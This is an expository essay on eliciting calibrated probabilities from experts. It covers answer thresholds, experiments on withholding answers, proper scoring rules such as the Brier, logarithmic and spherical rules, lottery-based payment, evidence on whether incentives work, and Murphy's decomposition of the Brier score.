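# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from experts and separating them from the willingness to give a firm answer

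## Firm answers and calibrated probabilities

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists how probable something is when records and experiments cannot settle the question. Volcanologists, engineers and intelligence analysts have long supplied such judgements, and people who study the risks of advanced AI now rely heavily on them. But an expert's answer is an imperfect guide to what the expert believes. Suppose two volcanologists both think an eruption this year is 70% likely, and a minister asks them whether the volcano will erupt. One says it will and the other declines to answer, because they differ in how sure they need to be before answering. The minister will probably conclude, wrongly, that the first has the stronger belief.

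Commitment is an expert's willingness to give a firm answer rather than a probability or no answer. An expert is willing to give a firm answer when the probability of being right is above a certain level, called the answer threshold. The first volcanologist's threshold is below 70% and the second's is above it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, of the events to which a calibrated expert gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen. Calibration alone does not make probabilities informative. Someone who gets half of a long list of questions right and puts 50% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those probabilities to pick out the correct answers. That requires resolution, which is how well an expert's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Resolution can also exist without calibration. Koriat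 and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a person who puts 41% on every correct answer and 40% on every wrong one. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but they can be used to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

Coverage is the share of questions that an expert is willing to answer. Experts can often improve their accuracy record by answering fewer questions. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's answer or range is right. Overprecise experts may have a reasonable threshold for giving a firm answer and still give one too often, because they feel 90% sure of beliefs that deserve 70% confidence. A run of firm answers may therefore come from a low threshold or from inflated confidence, and a listener cannot tell which from the answers alone.

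### Deriving the answer threshold

Suppose an expert gains 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for not answering. If the expert's probability of being right is p, answering earns an average of p − k(1 − p) points, which is more than 0 only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3, and about 91% for k = 10. To produce a desired threshold t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t) points.

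Both volcanologists may therefore be behaving sensibly. The first considers a wrong forecast about as bad as a right one is good, the second considers it three times as bad, and 70% falls between their thresholds. The derivation assumes that an expert cares only about the average score. An expert who dislikes gambles will require a higher probability before giving a firm forecast.

If abstaining also earns points, s, the threshold becomes (k + s)/(1 + k). *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting language models to abstain when they are unsure, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so the threshold is 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the question itself, arguing that people can't agree on the right amount of caution if it is left unstated. Even then, the penalty is easy to get wrong. *Abstention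 Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes a preprint that prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, where the formula gives 3.

On a yes-or-no question, an expert with a 75% threshold says yes when the event seems more than 75% likely, says no when it seems less than 25% likely, and otherwise gives no answer. A yes could mean 76% or 99%, and silence could mean anything from 25% to 75%. A listener can infer even these loose ranges only by knowing the threshold, which experts don't ordinarily announce. A silent expert may think the event is 50% likely and have a modest threshold, or think it is 90% likely and have a very strict one. Every yes, no or silence therefore depends on both how likely the expert thinks the event is and how bad the expert thinks an error would be.

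The *I-CALM* scheme offers a simple way to separate respondents' probabilities from their willingness to give a firm answer. Respondents who say "I don't know" are still asked for a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. Their decision to abstain then reflects their threshold for answering, and their belief is recorded separately as a number. A further scoring formula is needed to reward them for reporting that number honestly.

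### When people withhold an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith, psychologists at the University of Haifa, tested whether people follow a rule of this kind. In their model, a person thinks of the best available answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and volunteers it only if that probability passes a threshold that depends on the payoffs. Motivated partly by eyewitness testimony, they scored how much a person correctly reported separately from how accurate the report was. A witness who saw five people and correctly names three has reported 60% of them with 100% accuracy. If the witness adds a fourth person who was not there, accuracy falls to 75% and the first score stays at 60%.

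Raising the confidence threshold for answering improves accuracy, but each further gain in accuracy sacrifices more correct answers. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a calibrated person whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On a continuous scale, a person with threshold t answers a share 1 − t of the questions, gets (1 + t)/2 of those answers right, and therefore answers (1 − t²)/2 of all the questions correctly. Moving from no threshold to 50% raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers the share of all questions answered correctly by 12.5 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 90% raises accuracy by another 20 points and lowers that share by another 28 points.

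Their first experiment used 71 students and 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students had to produce the answers from memory, and others chose among five options. Everyone first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and stated the probability that each answer was right. Then they took the same test again with permission to skip questions. One group earned a shekel for each correct answer and lost a shekel for each error; the other group lost ten shekels for each error. Because the students stated their confidence before they heard about any penalty, the penalty could not have affected those probabilities.

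Students answered about 31 questions on average under the mild penalty and about 27 under the harsh one. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith found the confidence threshold that best separated the answers given from those withheld, and these thresholds accounted for 92% of all decisions. The average threshold was 61% under the mild penalty and 84% under the harsh one. The formula prescribes 50% and 91%, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. This may be partly because nobody had to pay a net loss, so an error cost less than the stated penalty for anyone already at zero. After adjusting for the groups' different starting levels, the harsher penalty raised the accuracy of the answers given from 81% to 89% and cut the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

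The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on experts. Thirty students answered 90 questions, some chosen because they tempt people into confident mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. On ordinary questions, the students' average confidence was 31% and they were right 28% of the time. On the deceptive ones, their confidence was 32% but they were right only 12% of the time. The confidence they required before answering was similar, at 68% for ordinary questions and 63% for deceptive ones. Being allowed to skip questions raised the accuracy of their answers from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones, well below the 50% they needed to break even. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a mix of ordinary and very difficult questions that was about as hard overall. On that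 set, accuracy still rose from 11% to 63%. People use their confidence to decide whether to answer, so a high threshold does little to prevent errors when confidence does not track the truth.

Half of these students took the compulsory test first, and half took the optional one first. On the optional test, those who had already answered everything and rated their confidence used an average confidence threshold of 75% for answering, against 56% for the others. The groups were small and most of the difference came from the deceptive questions, but the result suggests that the order of the tasks alone can make a person more or less willing to answer, which matters when designing interviews.

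The experiments show that confidence and the decision to answer can be measured separately, and that a payoff can change that decision after people have recorded their confidence. The participants were students answering quiz questions whose answers could be looked up, so the experiments did not test how well calibrated specialists' probabilities are.

### Informative answers and accurate ones

Witnesses who are unsure can give a vaguer answer instead of staying silent. A witness who cannot say that the accident happened at 5:17 can say that it happened between 5:00 and 5:30, or in the late afternoon. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, treat vagueness as a second way of managing the risk of error. In the simplest version of their account, the witness gives the most precise answer in which they are at least, say, 90%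 confident. A vaguer answer is nearly always safer, so people must also have some reason to be precise.

Listeners may prefer a precise estimate that is wrong to a vague one that is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates made by others. One question, also described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), concerned the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Respondents learned that the correct figure was 159 and then chose between two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety per cent preferred the narrower range, even though it excluded the correct figure. In an earlier study, reported in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), respondents imagined being a senator with two aides, saw each aide's range next to the true figure, and said which aide they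 would rather consult in future. A formula that traded off the width of a range against the size of its error predicted their preferences.

Error in that formula is the distance between the truth and the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range. For the United Nations question, an estimate of 120–140 has an error of about 1.5, while 130–132 has an error of about 14. Listeners tolerate a near miss from someone who claimed little precision, but they are much less tolerant of a range too wide to use.

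The 1997 paper studied the people who produce estimates. Three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 questions. The first group gave ranges at whatever level of precision felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked in conversation. The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the truth, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus margin. The ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the first group's, and the median respondent in the second group would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges were still informative, since wider ones tended to go with larger errors (the average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the group).

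Yaniv and Foster conclude that a range signals how large an error to expect, and that people narrow it out of courtesy to the listener. The main alternative explanation is overprecision, meaning that people give narrow ranges because they are too sure of their estimates. Ranges alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* instead asks for a single figure and penalizes errors more in one direction than the other. People who know how uncertain their figure is should shade it towards the side with the smaller penalty, and shade it more when they are more uncertain. Participants shaded their estimates less than their actual knowledge warranted. A listener's preference for narrow ranges cannot explain this result, so courtesy is at most part of the explanation. The experiment also shows that even a point estimate changes with the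 penalties for error, so it is not automatically a report of belief.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers in which their confidence fell below their own threshold, because an answer vague enough to meet it would have been embarrassingly uninformative. They did this particularly when they knew little. The option to answer "don't know" let them avoid both kinds of answer. A panel that requires an answer to every question may therefore get overly precise answers, especially from the members who know least.

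### Reputation, norms and audience

If the threshold for giving a firm answer depends on the perceived consequences of error, changing those consequences can change what experts say without changing what they believe. The clearest evidence comes from examinations. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) studied 406 men and women sitting a practice test. When wrong answers carried no penalty, all test-takers answered every question. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence, so the women's additional skipped questions did not indicate greater doubt. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues) also found that women answered fewer questions among trained candidates in a high-stakes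 professional examination, though the difference varied across candidates.

Expertise seems to shift the threshold for giving a firm answer. According to *Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 technical report, people prefer betting on their own belief to betting on a chance event of matched probability when they feel they know the subject, and prefer the chance event when they don't. A specialist may therefore give a firm answer in their own field at a probability that would stop them from giving one in a neighbouring field. The report concludes that inferring beliefs from such choices is exceedingly difficult, perhaps impossible.

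Concern for reputation can make experts either less or more willing to commit themselves. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, told a conference panel in June 2026 that high-status experts have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "The best they can do is tie" and they may lose standing if they are wrong. Instead, Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports, they use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. An adviser who is still building a reputation, and whose client wants a plan, has the opposite incentive. Yaniv and Foster add that an audience rewards an informative answer immediately but can reward accuracy only once the facts are known.

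The threshold formula can include that delay. Suppose the audience immediately gives an expert 1 point for any firm answer, and the expert loses 4 points if an error later comes to light, for a net loss of 3. If every error comes to light, the threshold is 75%, as for k = 3. If only half do, it drops to 50%. If a quarter or fewer do, the expert gains by answering firmly whatever they believe. In a profession that frowns on bold claims, the delay instead discourages firm answers, because the disapproval is immediate and being proved right comes too late to make up for it.

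Questions about catastrophe from advanced AI sit near the far end of that scale. No outcome will soon settle whether such systems will cause a disaster within several decades, so a confident expert on either side can go a whole career without being corrected. The two possible errors may also carry very different penalties. Suppose an expert's penalty for a false alarm is nine times the reward for a right answer, while the penalty for a false reassurance only equals that reward. This expert will predict catastrophe only above 90%, but will deny it at anything below 50%. The expert could therefore think a catastrophe 45% likely and consistently tell a committee that it will not happen.

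## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

An expert who thinks a catastrophe is 45% likely but tells a committee it will not happen may be responding to lopsided penalties. If asked for a probability instead, the expert may shade it for the same reasons, because the number has consequences too. The usual remedy is to set those consequences deliberately with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) treats a scoring rule as a menu. Each probability on it carries one payoff if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so an expert who states a number is choosing a pair of payoffs. Under a proper rule, an expert whose belief is 45% does best in expectation with the pair listed under 45%.

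### Why the Brier score is proper

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a loss, so lower is better. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability p and reports q. In the expert's own view, the loss will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out the brackets gives the expected loss:

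p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the expert's belief, p, so the report, q, affects the expected loss only through (q − p)². That term is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected loss. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points adds 0.09 to the expected loss, but exaggerating by 10 points adds only 0.01. The small penalty for small exaggerations will matter when people have other reasons to misreport.

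The unavoidable part of the loss is 0.25 for a belief of 50% and 0.09 for a belief of 90%. A low score can therefore come from easy questions as well as from skill, so experts can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

### Rules that reward false certainty

Squaring the error matters because a penalty based on plain distance rewards exaggeration. Suppose an expert who believes an event is 70% likely reports a probability q and loses |q − x| points, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert honestly reports 70%, they lose 0.3 points with probability 0.7 and 0.7 points with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.42. If they report 100%, they lose nothing if the event happens and 1 point if it doesn't, for an average of 0.30. Under the Brier score, they also lose 0.30 on average by reporting 100%, but only 0.21 by reporting 70%.

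If an expert believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability q, the expected loss under the distance rule is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the report is 100%. In general, anyone whose belief is above 50% minimises their expected loss by reporting 100%, and anyone whose belief is below 50% does so by reporting 0%. An organiser who used this rule would get firm answers from people with moderate beliefs, and might well diagnose overprecision in experts who were only following the incentives.

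A linear rule, which penalizes a guess by its distance from the truth, is suited to eliciting medians, because the median of a person's beliefs is the guess that minimizes that distance on average. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), an experimental study, uses a linear rule to elicit people's median guesses about quantities and a quadratic rule, the Brier score in another form, to elicit probabilities. For an event coded 1 or 0, the median is 1 whenever the event seems more likely than not, so under a linear rule a person who believes the event is 70% likely does best to report 100%.

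Counting right answers has a similar defect. An expert who earns a point for each correct yes or no should give whichever answer seems more likely, so the organiser learns only whether the expert's probability is above or below 50%. Penalising errors and allowing abstention changes how confident the expert must be to answer, but the organiser still learns only whether the expert's confidence is above or below that threshold.

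Knowing whether an expert's probability is above a single threshold reveals very little about it, but knowing this for every threshold determines it completely. Suppose an official will evacuate a town if the chance of an eruption is above t. The loss is t for an unnecessary evacuation and 1 − t for failing to evacuate before an eruption. If the probability of an eruption is believed to be p, the expected loss is (1 − p)t from evacuating and p(1 − t) from staying, so evacuating is better exactly when p is above t. Suppose the expert reports q without knowing t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the official evacuates if q is above t. Averaged over all values of t, the loss is (1 − q)²/2 if the volcano erupts and q²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score in each case. The Brier score can therefore be read, up to a factor of two, as the average loss from acting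 on an expert's number across users who differ in how sure they need to be.

### Logarithmic and spherical rules

Many other rules are proper, including the logarithmic rule. Its loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

Under the spherical rule, an expert who reports probability q scores q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event happens and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. If the pair (q, 1 − q) is drawn as an arrow on a graph, dividing by the square root scales the arrow to length 1. The rule is called spherical because this puts the arrow's tip on a circle, or on a sphere when there are three possible outcomes. The expected score equals the length of the arrow for the expert's belief, (p, 1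 − p), multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the reported one. It is highest when the two arrows point in the same direction, which requires q = p.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors:

| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical loss (1 minus the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
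| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The Brier and spherical losses cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit and is infinite for someone who gives 100% to an event that does not happen. The logarithmic rule also penalizes a misreport of a given size more heavily near 0% or 100%. Reporting 60% instead of a true 70% adds about 0.02 to the expected logarithmic loss, and reporting 89% instead of a true 99% adds about 0.08. Each of these misreports adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss. This difference matters most for very small probabilities, which need separate treatment.

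Proper scoring rules all reward honest probabilities, but they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose 19 out of 20 events happen, and one forecaster gave every event 99.9% while another gave 80%. The bolder forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.05 against 0.07, but the worse average logarithmic loss, 0.35 against 0.29, because the one event that didn't happen adds almost 7 to their total logarithmic loss.

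With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both give the eventual winner of an election 60%. One splits the remaining 40% evenly between two losing candidates, and the other puts it all on one of them. They get the same logarithmic score, but the even split scores better under the Brier and spherical rules.

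### From weather forecasts to a general theory

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in 1950 to check weather forecasts without tempting forecasters to state forecasts they did not believe. His original version summed the squared errors over every category, so for a yes-or-no event it is twice the score used here.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist, described the whole family of proper rules in 1956. His result is easiest to see on a graph of expected loss against the expert's belief p. For a fixed report q, the expected Brier loss is a straight line from q² at p = 0 to (1 − q)² at p = 1. An honest expert's expected loss follows the curve p(1 − p). Each line touches this curve where the belief equals the report and lies above it everywhere else. Any other curve that bends downwards throughout also gives a proper rule, with its tangent lines as the expected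 losses for fixed reports. There are therefore infinitely many proper rules, and choosing among them requires some further criterion.

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971 to explain how to elicit personal probabilities, and extended it to expectations about quantities. In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery combined the results in a general treatment covering forecasts of whole distributions and of ranges.

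### Risk aversion and payment by lottery

The proof of properness assumes that an expert wants the best average score. Experts who are paid in proportion to their scores may also care about risk. Under the Brier score, a report of 50% loses 0.25 whatever happens, so it works as insurance. Suppose the payment is $100 × (1 − the Brier score), and an expert values money in proportion to the square root of the amount. If this expert's belief is 80%, the best report is about 74%. Economists found that paid reports drifted towards the middle, and many attributed this to risk aversion.

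Their main response was to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a general method: the respondent wins a fixed prize if the prediction error is smaller than a random number, and receives a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. Healy and Kagel, economists who compare elicitation methods, also credit Savage with the underlying idea. For a probability, the usual version gives someone who reports q a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of the prize if the event happens and a 1 − q² chance if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely then faces these chances:

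| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance, given a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The only possible results are winning and not winning, so a cautious person and a gambler should both want the highest overall chance of winning. Ordinary risk aversion no longer gives anyone a reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

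Matching probabilities is another lottery-based method. The respondent reports a probability q, and a computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q, the respondent gets a bet that wins a prize if the event happens. If r is above q, the respondent gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability r. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely but reports 80% will get the bet when r is between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the ticket has a better chance of winning. If they report 60%, they will get the ticket when r is between 0.6 and 0.7, even though they think the bet is more likely to win. Economists often call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, after a related procedure for finding out what people would pay for something.

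Both methods still assume that a prize is worth the same to the respondent whether or not the event happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* calls this assumption perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people to report their beliefs. For example, a volcanologist who lives below the crater may value money much more after an eruption. The assumption also fails if people enjoy some bets for their own sake, as when they prefer to bet on their own judgement in fields they feel they know.

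Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much a preference for betting on oneself distorts reported probabilities. Participants estimated their chance of finishing in the top half on a task. Under matching probabilities, a higher report makes it more likely that a person's own performance will decide the prize. In the comparison condition, participants chose between betting on their performance in that task and betting on their performance in another, so both options were bets on themselves. Reported beliefs were 18% higher under matching probabilities than the true beliefs estimated from the comparison condition. Motives other than money accounted for at least 68% of what would normally have counted as overconfidence. A second experiment found that people like betting that they have done well but dislike betting that they have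 done badly, so these motives can also distort reports under the binarized rule, which sometimes rewards poor performance.

Paying for an accurate forecast can also interfere with a related decision. Suppose an adviser recommends an evacuation and will earn a bonus if the volcano erupts. The adviser can hedge against there being no eruption by reporting a lower probability than they believe, or can change the recommendation to suit the forecast payment. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies which questions allow truthful reports to earn a reward without distorting the original decision. A common precaution is to pay for either the decision or the forecast, chosen at random. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a review of ways to elicit beliefs, considers this helpful but imperfect.

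### Winning a contest

A proper rule can also fail to reward honesty when only the best score wins a prize. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event is 70% likely, and the organisers break ties at random. If everyone is honest, each forecaster has a 1% chance of winning. If one forecaster reports 100% while the others remain honest, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so has a 70% chance. Exaggerating worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize does not depend on the expected score. Adding more questions weakens the incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it, because a forecaster who is not much more skilled than the others still needs unusual forecasts to finish first in a large field. Reputation can create the same incentive if the public remembers only the analyst who correctly predicted a surprise.

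Organisers can restore honesty by awarding the prize through a lottery. Convert each forecaster's average result into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and with n forecasters set each one's chance of winning to:

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n

These chances add up to 1, and a forecaster can improve their chance only by improving their own expected score. However, luck largely decides who wins. In a field of 100, a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.1 better than everyone else's has a 1.1% chance of the prize, while each rival has about a 1% chance. Organizers must still publish a table of scores to show who forecast well, and forecasters who care about their place in it have the original incentive to exaggerate.

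### Do people respond to the incentives?

A rule can be proper on paper and still fail because people do not see that honesty pays. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this for the binarized rule. Since nobody can observe a real belief directly, they asked about probabilities that they had already told the participants. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that a random draw would select the red one (3 in 10, for example), and then reported how likely red was. The correct report was simply the number they had just read. They did this in ten rounds, with $8 prizes at stake. Every group, of about 60 students each, heard that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment:

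| Information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the given probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accurate reporting is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the payoff numbers were nearly twice as likely to misreport as those who saw none, and most of the extra errors went towards 50%. When the given probability wasn't 50%, 28% of reports moved towards the middle among students who saw the numbers, compared with 6% among those who didn't. Some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize. Moving a report towards 50% reduces expected winnings only slightly, since reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall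 chance of winning by one percentage point, or about 8 cents on an $8 prize. Students' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

Another group of 60 began without payoff numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. In a further test that did not mention beliefs, 162 people chose among pairs of lottery tickets, knowing that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their mistakes tended towards pairs whose two tickets had similar chances. The problem therefore lies at least partly in how people value the payoffs, so explaining probability more clearly would not necessarily fix it.

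The ordinary quadratic rule did no better. In an online version with 60 students in each group, showing the payoff numbers raised false reports from 26% to 39% for probabilities other than 50%. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original laboratory data, with no new participants, and confirmed the pull towards 50%.

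Distortions of this size can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which people estimated their chance of winning a four-person arithmetic tournament. When participants saw no payoff numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers who used only the version with payoff numbers would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

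All of these groups could earn a prize, so the experiments show the effect of displaying the payoffs, but not whether paying for accuracy is better than simply asking. Burdea and Woon (2021, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*) made that comparison with 470 people from an online labour market. About a third received 20 cents for each belief, whatever they reported. The others got full instructions for either the binarized rule or matching probabilities, and earned a similar amount on average. Everyone gave probabilities for physical events such as die rolls, for the truth of factual statements, and for whether other people would know those facts.

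Average accuracy on the physical events did not differ between the three methods, although the lottery-based payments improved accuracy among less-educated participants. The payments made more difference on knowledge questions. People on the flat fee gave the most answers of exactly 50%, and people under the binarized rule the fewest. Burdea and Woon suggest that incentives help here more by making people think than by formally protecting against dishonesty. People on the flat fee also took the least time. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, again found that the incentive methods required significantly more mental effort than unpaid questions.

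Incentives produced more answers of 50% in Pittsburgh and fewer online. These results are compatible because an answer of 50% can come from a wish for insurance or from a reluctance to think. The Pittsburgh students already knew the correct number, so they had little to think about, and they could see from the payoffs how to reduce their risk. The online participants had to work out how much they knew about, say, West Virginia's role in the Civil War, and those on a flat fee earned nothing extra by trying.

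Reviews disagree about how much payment helps. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules outperformed improper ones, and both outperformed unpaid questions. Charness and colleagues conclude that unpaid questions seem to do as well as the more complex payment methods. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. According to Burdea and Woon, laboratory studies suggest that beliefs elicited with proper rules better predict what the same people do later, but are no more accurate. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

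Incentives are therefore most useful when a question takes effort and the respondent might otherwise write down a default answer, or when an honest answer would be embarrassing. They are more likely to distort the answers of people who have already thought carefully and then see a payoff table that makes 50% look safe. Almost all of this evidence comes from students and online workers playing for small sums, so we mostly have to infer how specialists would respond. An $8 prize may have little effect on a specialist whose reputation is at stake.

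A sensible compromise is to use a proper rule, tell respondents truthfully that honesty gives them the best expected result, and provide the formula on request. In Pittsburgh, only one of the 60 students who could ask for the formula did so. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which simply telling people that truthfulness would maximize their reward produced more accurate reports than a proper scoring rule did. That statement would be false, and therefore dishonest, in a contest where the best score wins the prize.

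Charness and colleagues prefer simpler payments where the question allows them, such as a fixed prize for correctly guessing how many of ten people will make a certain choice. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision, for instance only whether a belief is above 30% when a decision would change at that threshold. The stakes on either side of the threshold can then be large enough for people to notice. The answer is enough for an official who will evacuate above 30%, but an official with a different threshold would have to ask again.

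## Measuring calibration apart from willingness to answer

An honest probability can still be wrong, and a single outcome rarely shows whether it was. If an expert gives an eruption a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sensible. Checking calibration therefore means comparing many probabilities with their outcomes.

### Drawing a calibration curve

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, describes how to measure calibration. The organisers collect many probabilities for statements whose truth they know or will soon know. They sort these probabilities into groups, such as 60% to 69%, and work out what share of the statements in each group turned out to be true. They then plot that share against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated expert's points lie on the diagonal, where the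 two figures are equal.

Overconfidence looks different on different scales. If an expert picks the more likely of two answers and then gives the probability that it is right, the probabilities run from 50% to 100%, and an overconfident expert's points fall below the diagonal. If the expert gives the probability of a stated event, the scale starts at 0%, and overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal because events given 90% happen less often than that and events given 10% happen more often. A curve that lies below the diagonal along its whole length instead shows that the expert overestimates the probability of such events in general.

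The curve leaves out resolution, so even an expert who says 50% every time can have a point exactly on the diagonal.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that measure calibration and resolution separately. Take a group of forecasts that all state the probability P, and suppose that a share f of the events happen. The group's average Brier score is f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P². By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, this equals f(1 − f) + (P − f)². If b is the share of all the events that happen, averaging over every forecast gives:

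Brier score = average of (P − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The average of (P − f)² is the calibration error, which is zero when every stated probability matches its group's frequency. The average of (f − b)² is the resolution, which lowers the score and grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty of the questions, which the expert cannot control.

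Suppose that half of 100 events happen. Expert A gives a probability of 90% to 50 of them, of which 70% happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 30% happen. Expert B also divides the events into two groups of 50, but gives a probability of 60% to the first group, of which 60% happen, and 40% to the second, of which 40% happen.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
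|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert B: 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Expert A, corrected to 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Expert A knew more than B but was overconfident, and so scores slightly worse than B and no better than someone who says 50% every time. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error is exactly the improvement in score from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair calibration in this way but cannot improve resolution. An official who knows A's record can read 90% as 70% and do better than by listening to B, but one who has to take the numbers at face value is better off with B.

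The example also shows how inflated confidence differs from a low answer threshold. If both experts give a firm yes or no whenever they feel at least 75% sure, A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while B answers none. Since they use the same threshold, the difference comes from A's inflated confidence. With corrected probabilities, A would answer none either.

In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) complained that psychologists studied calibration almost exclusively and neglected resolution. In his view, a sensible investor should prefer a market analyst whose forecasts are badly calibrated but perfectly separate price rises from other outcomes over a calibrated analyst whose forecasts do not.

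The uncertainty term matters when experts have faced different questions. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, so saying 10% every time would have scored 0.09. Among the second's patients, 45% had it, so saying 45% every time would have scored about 0.25. The second diagnostician therefore added information, while the first did worse than a constant forecast despite having the better raw score.

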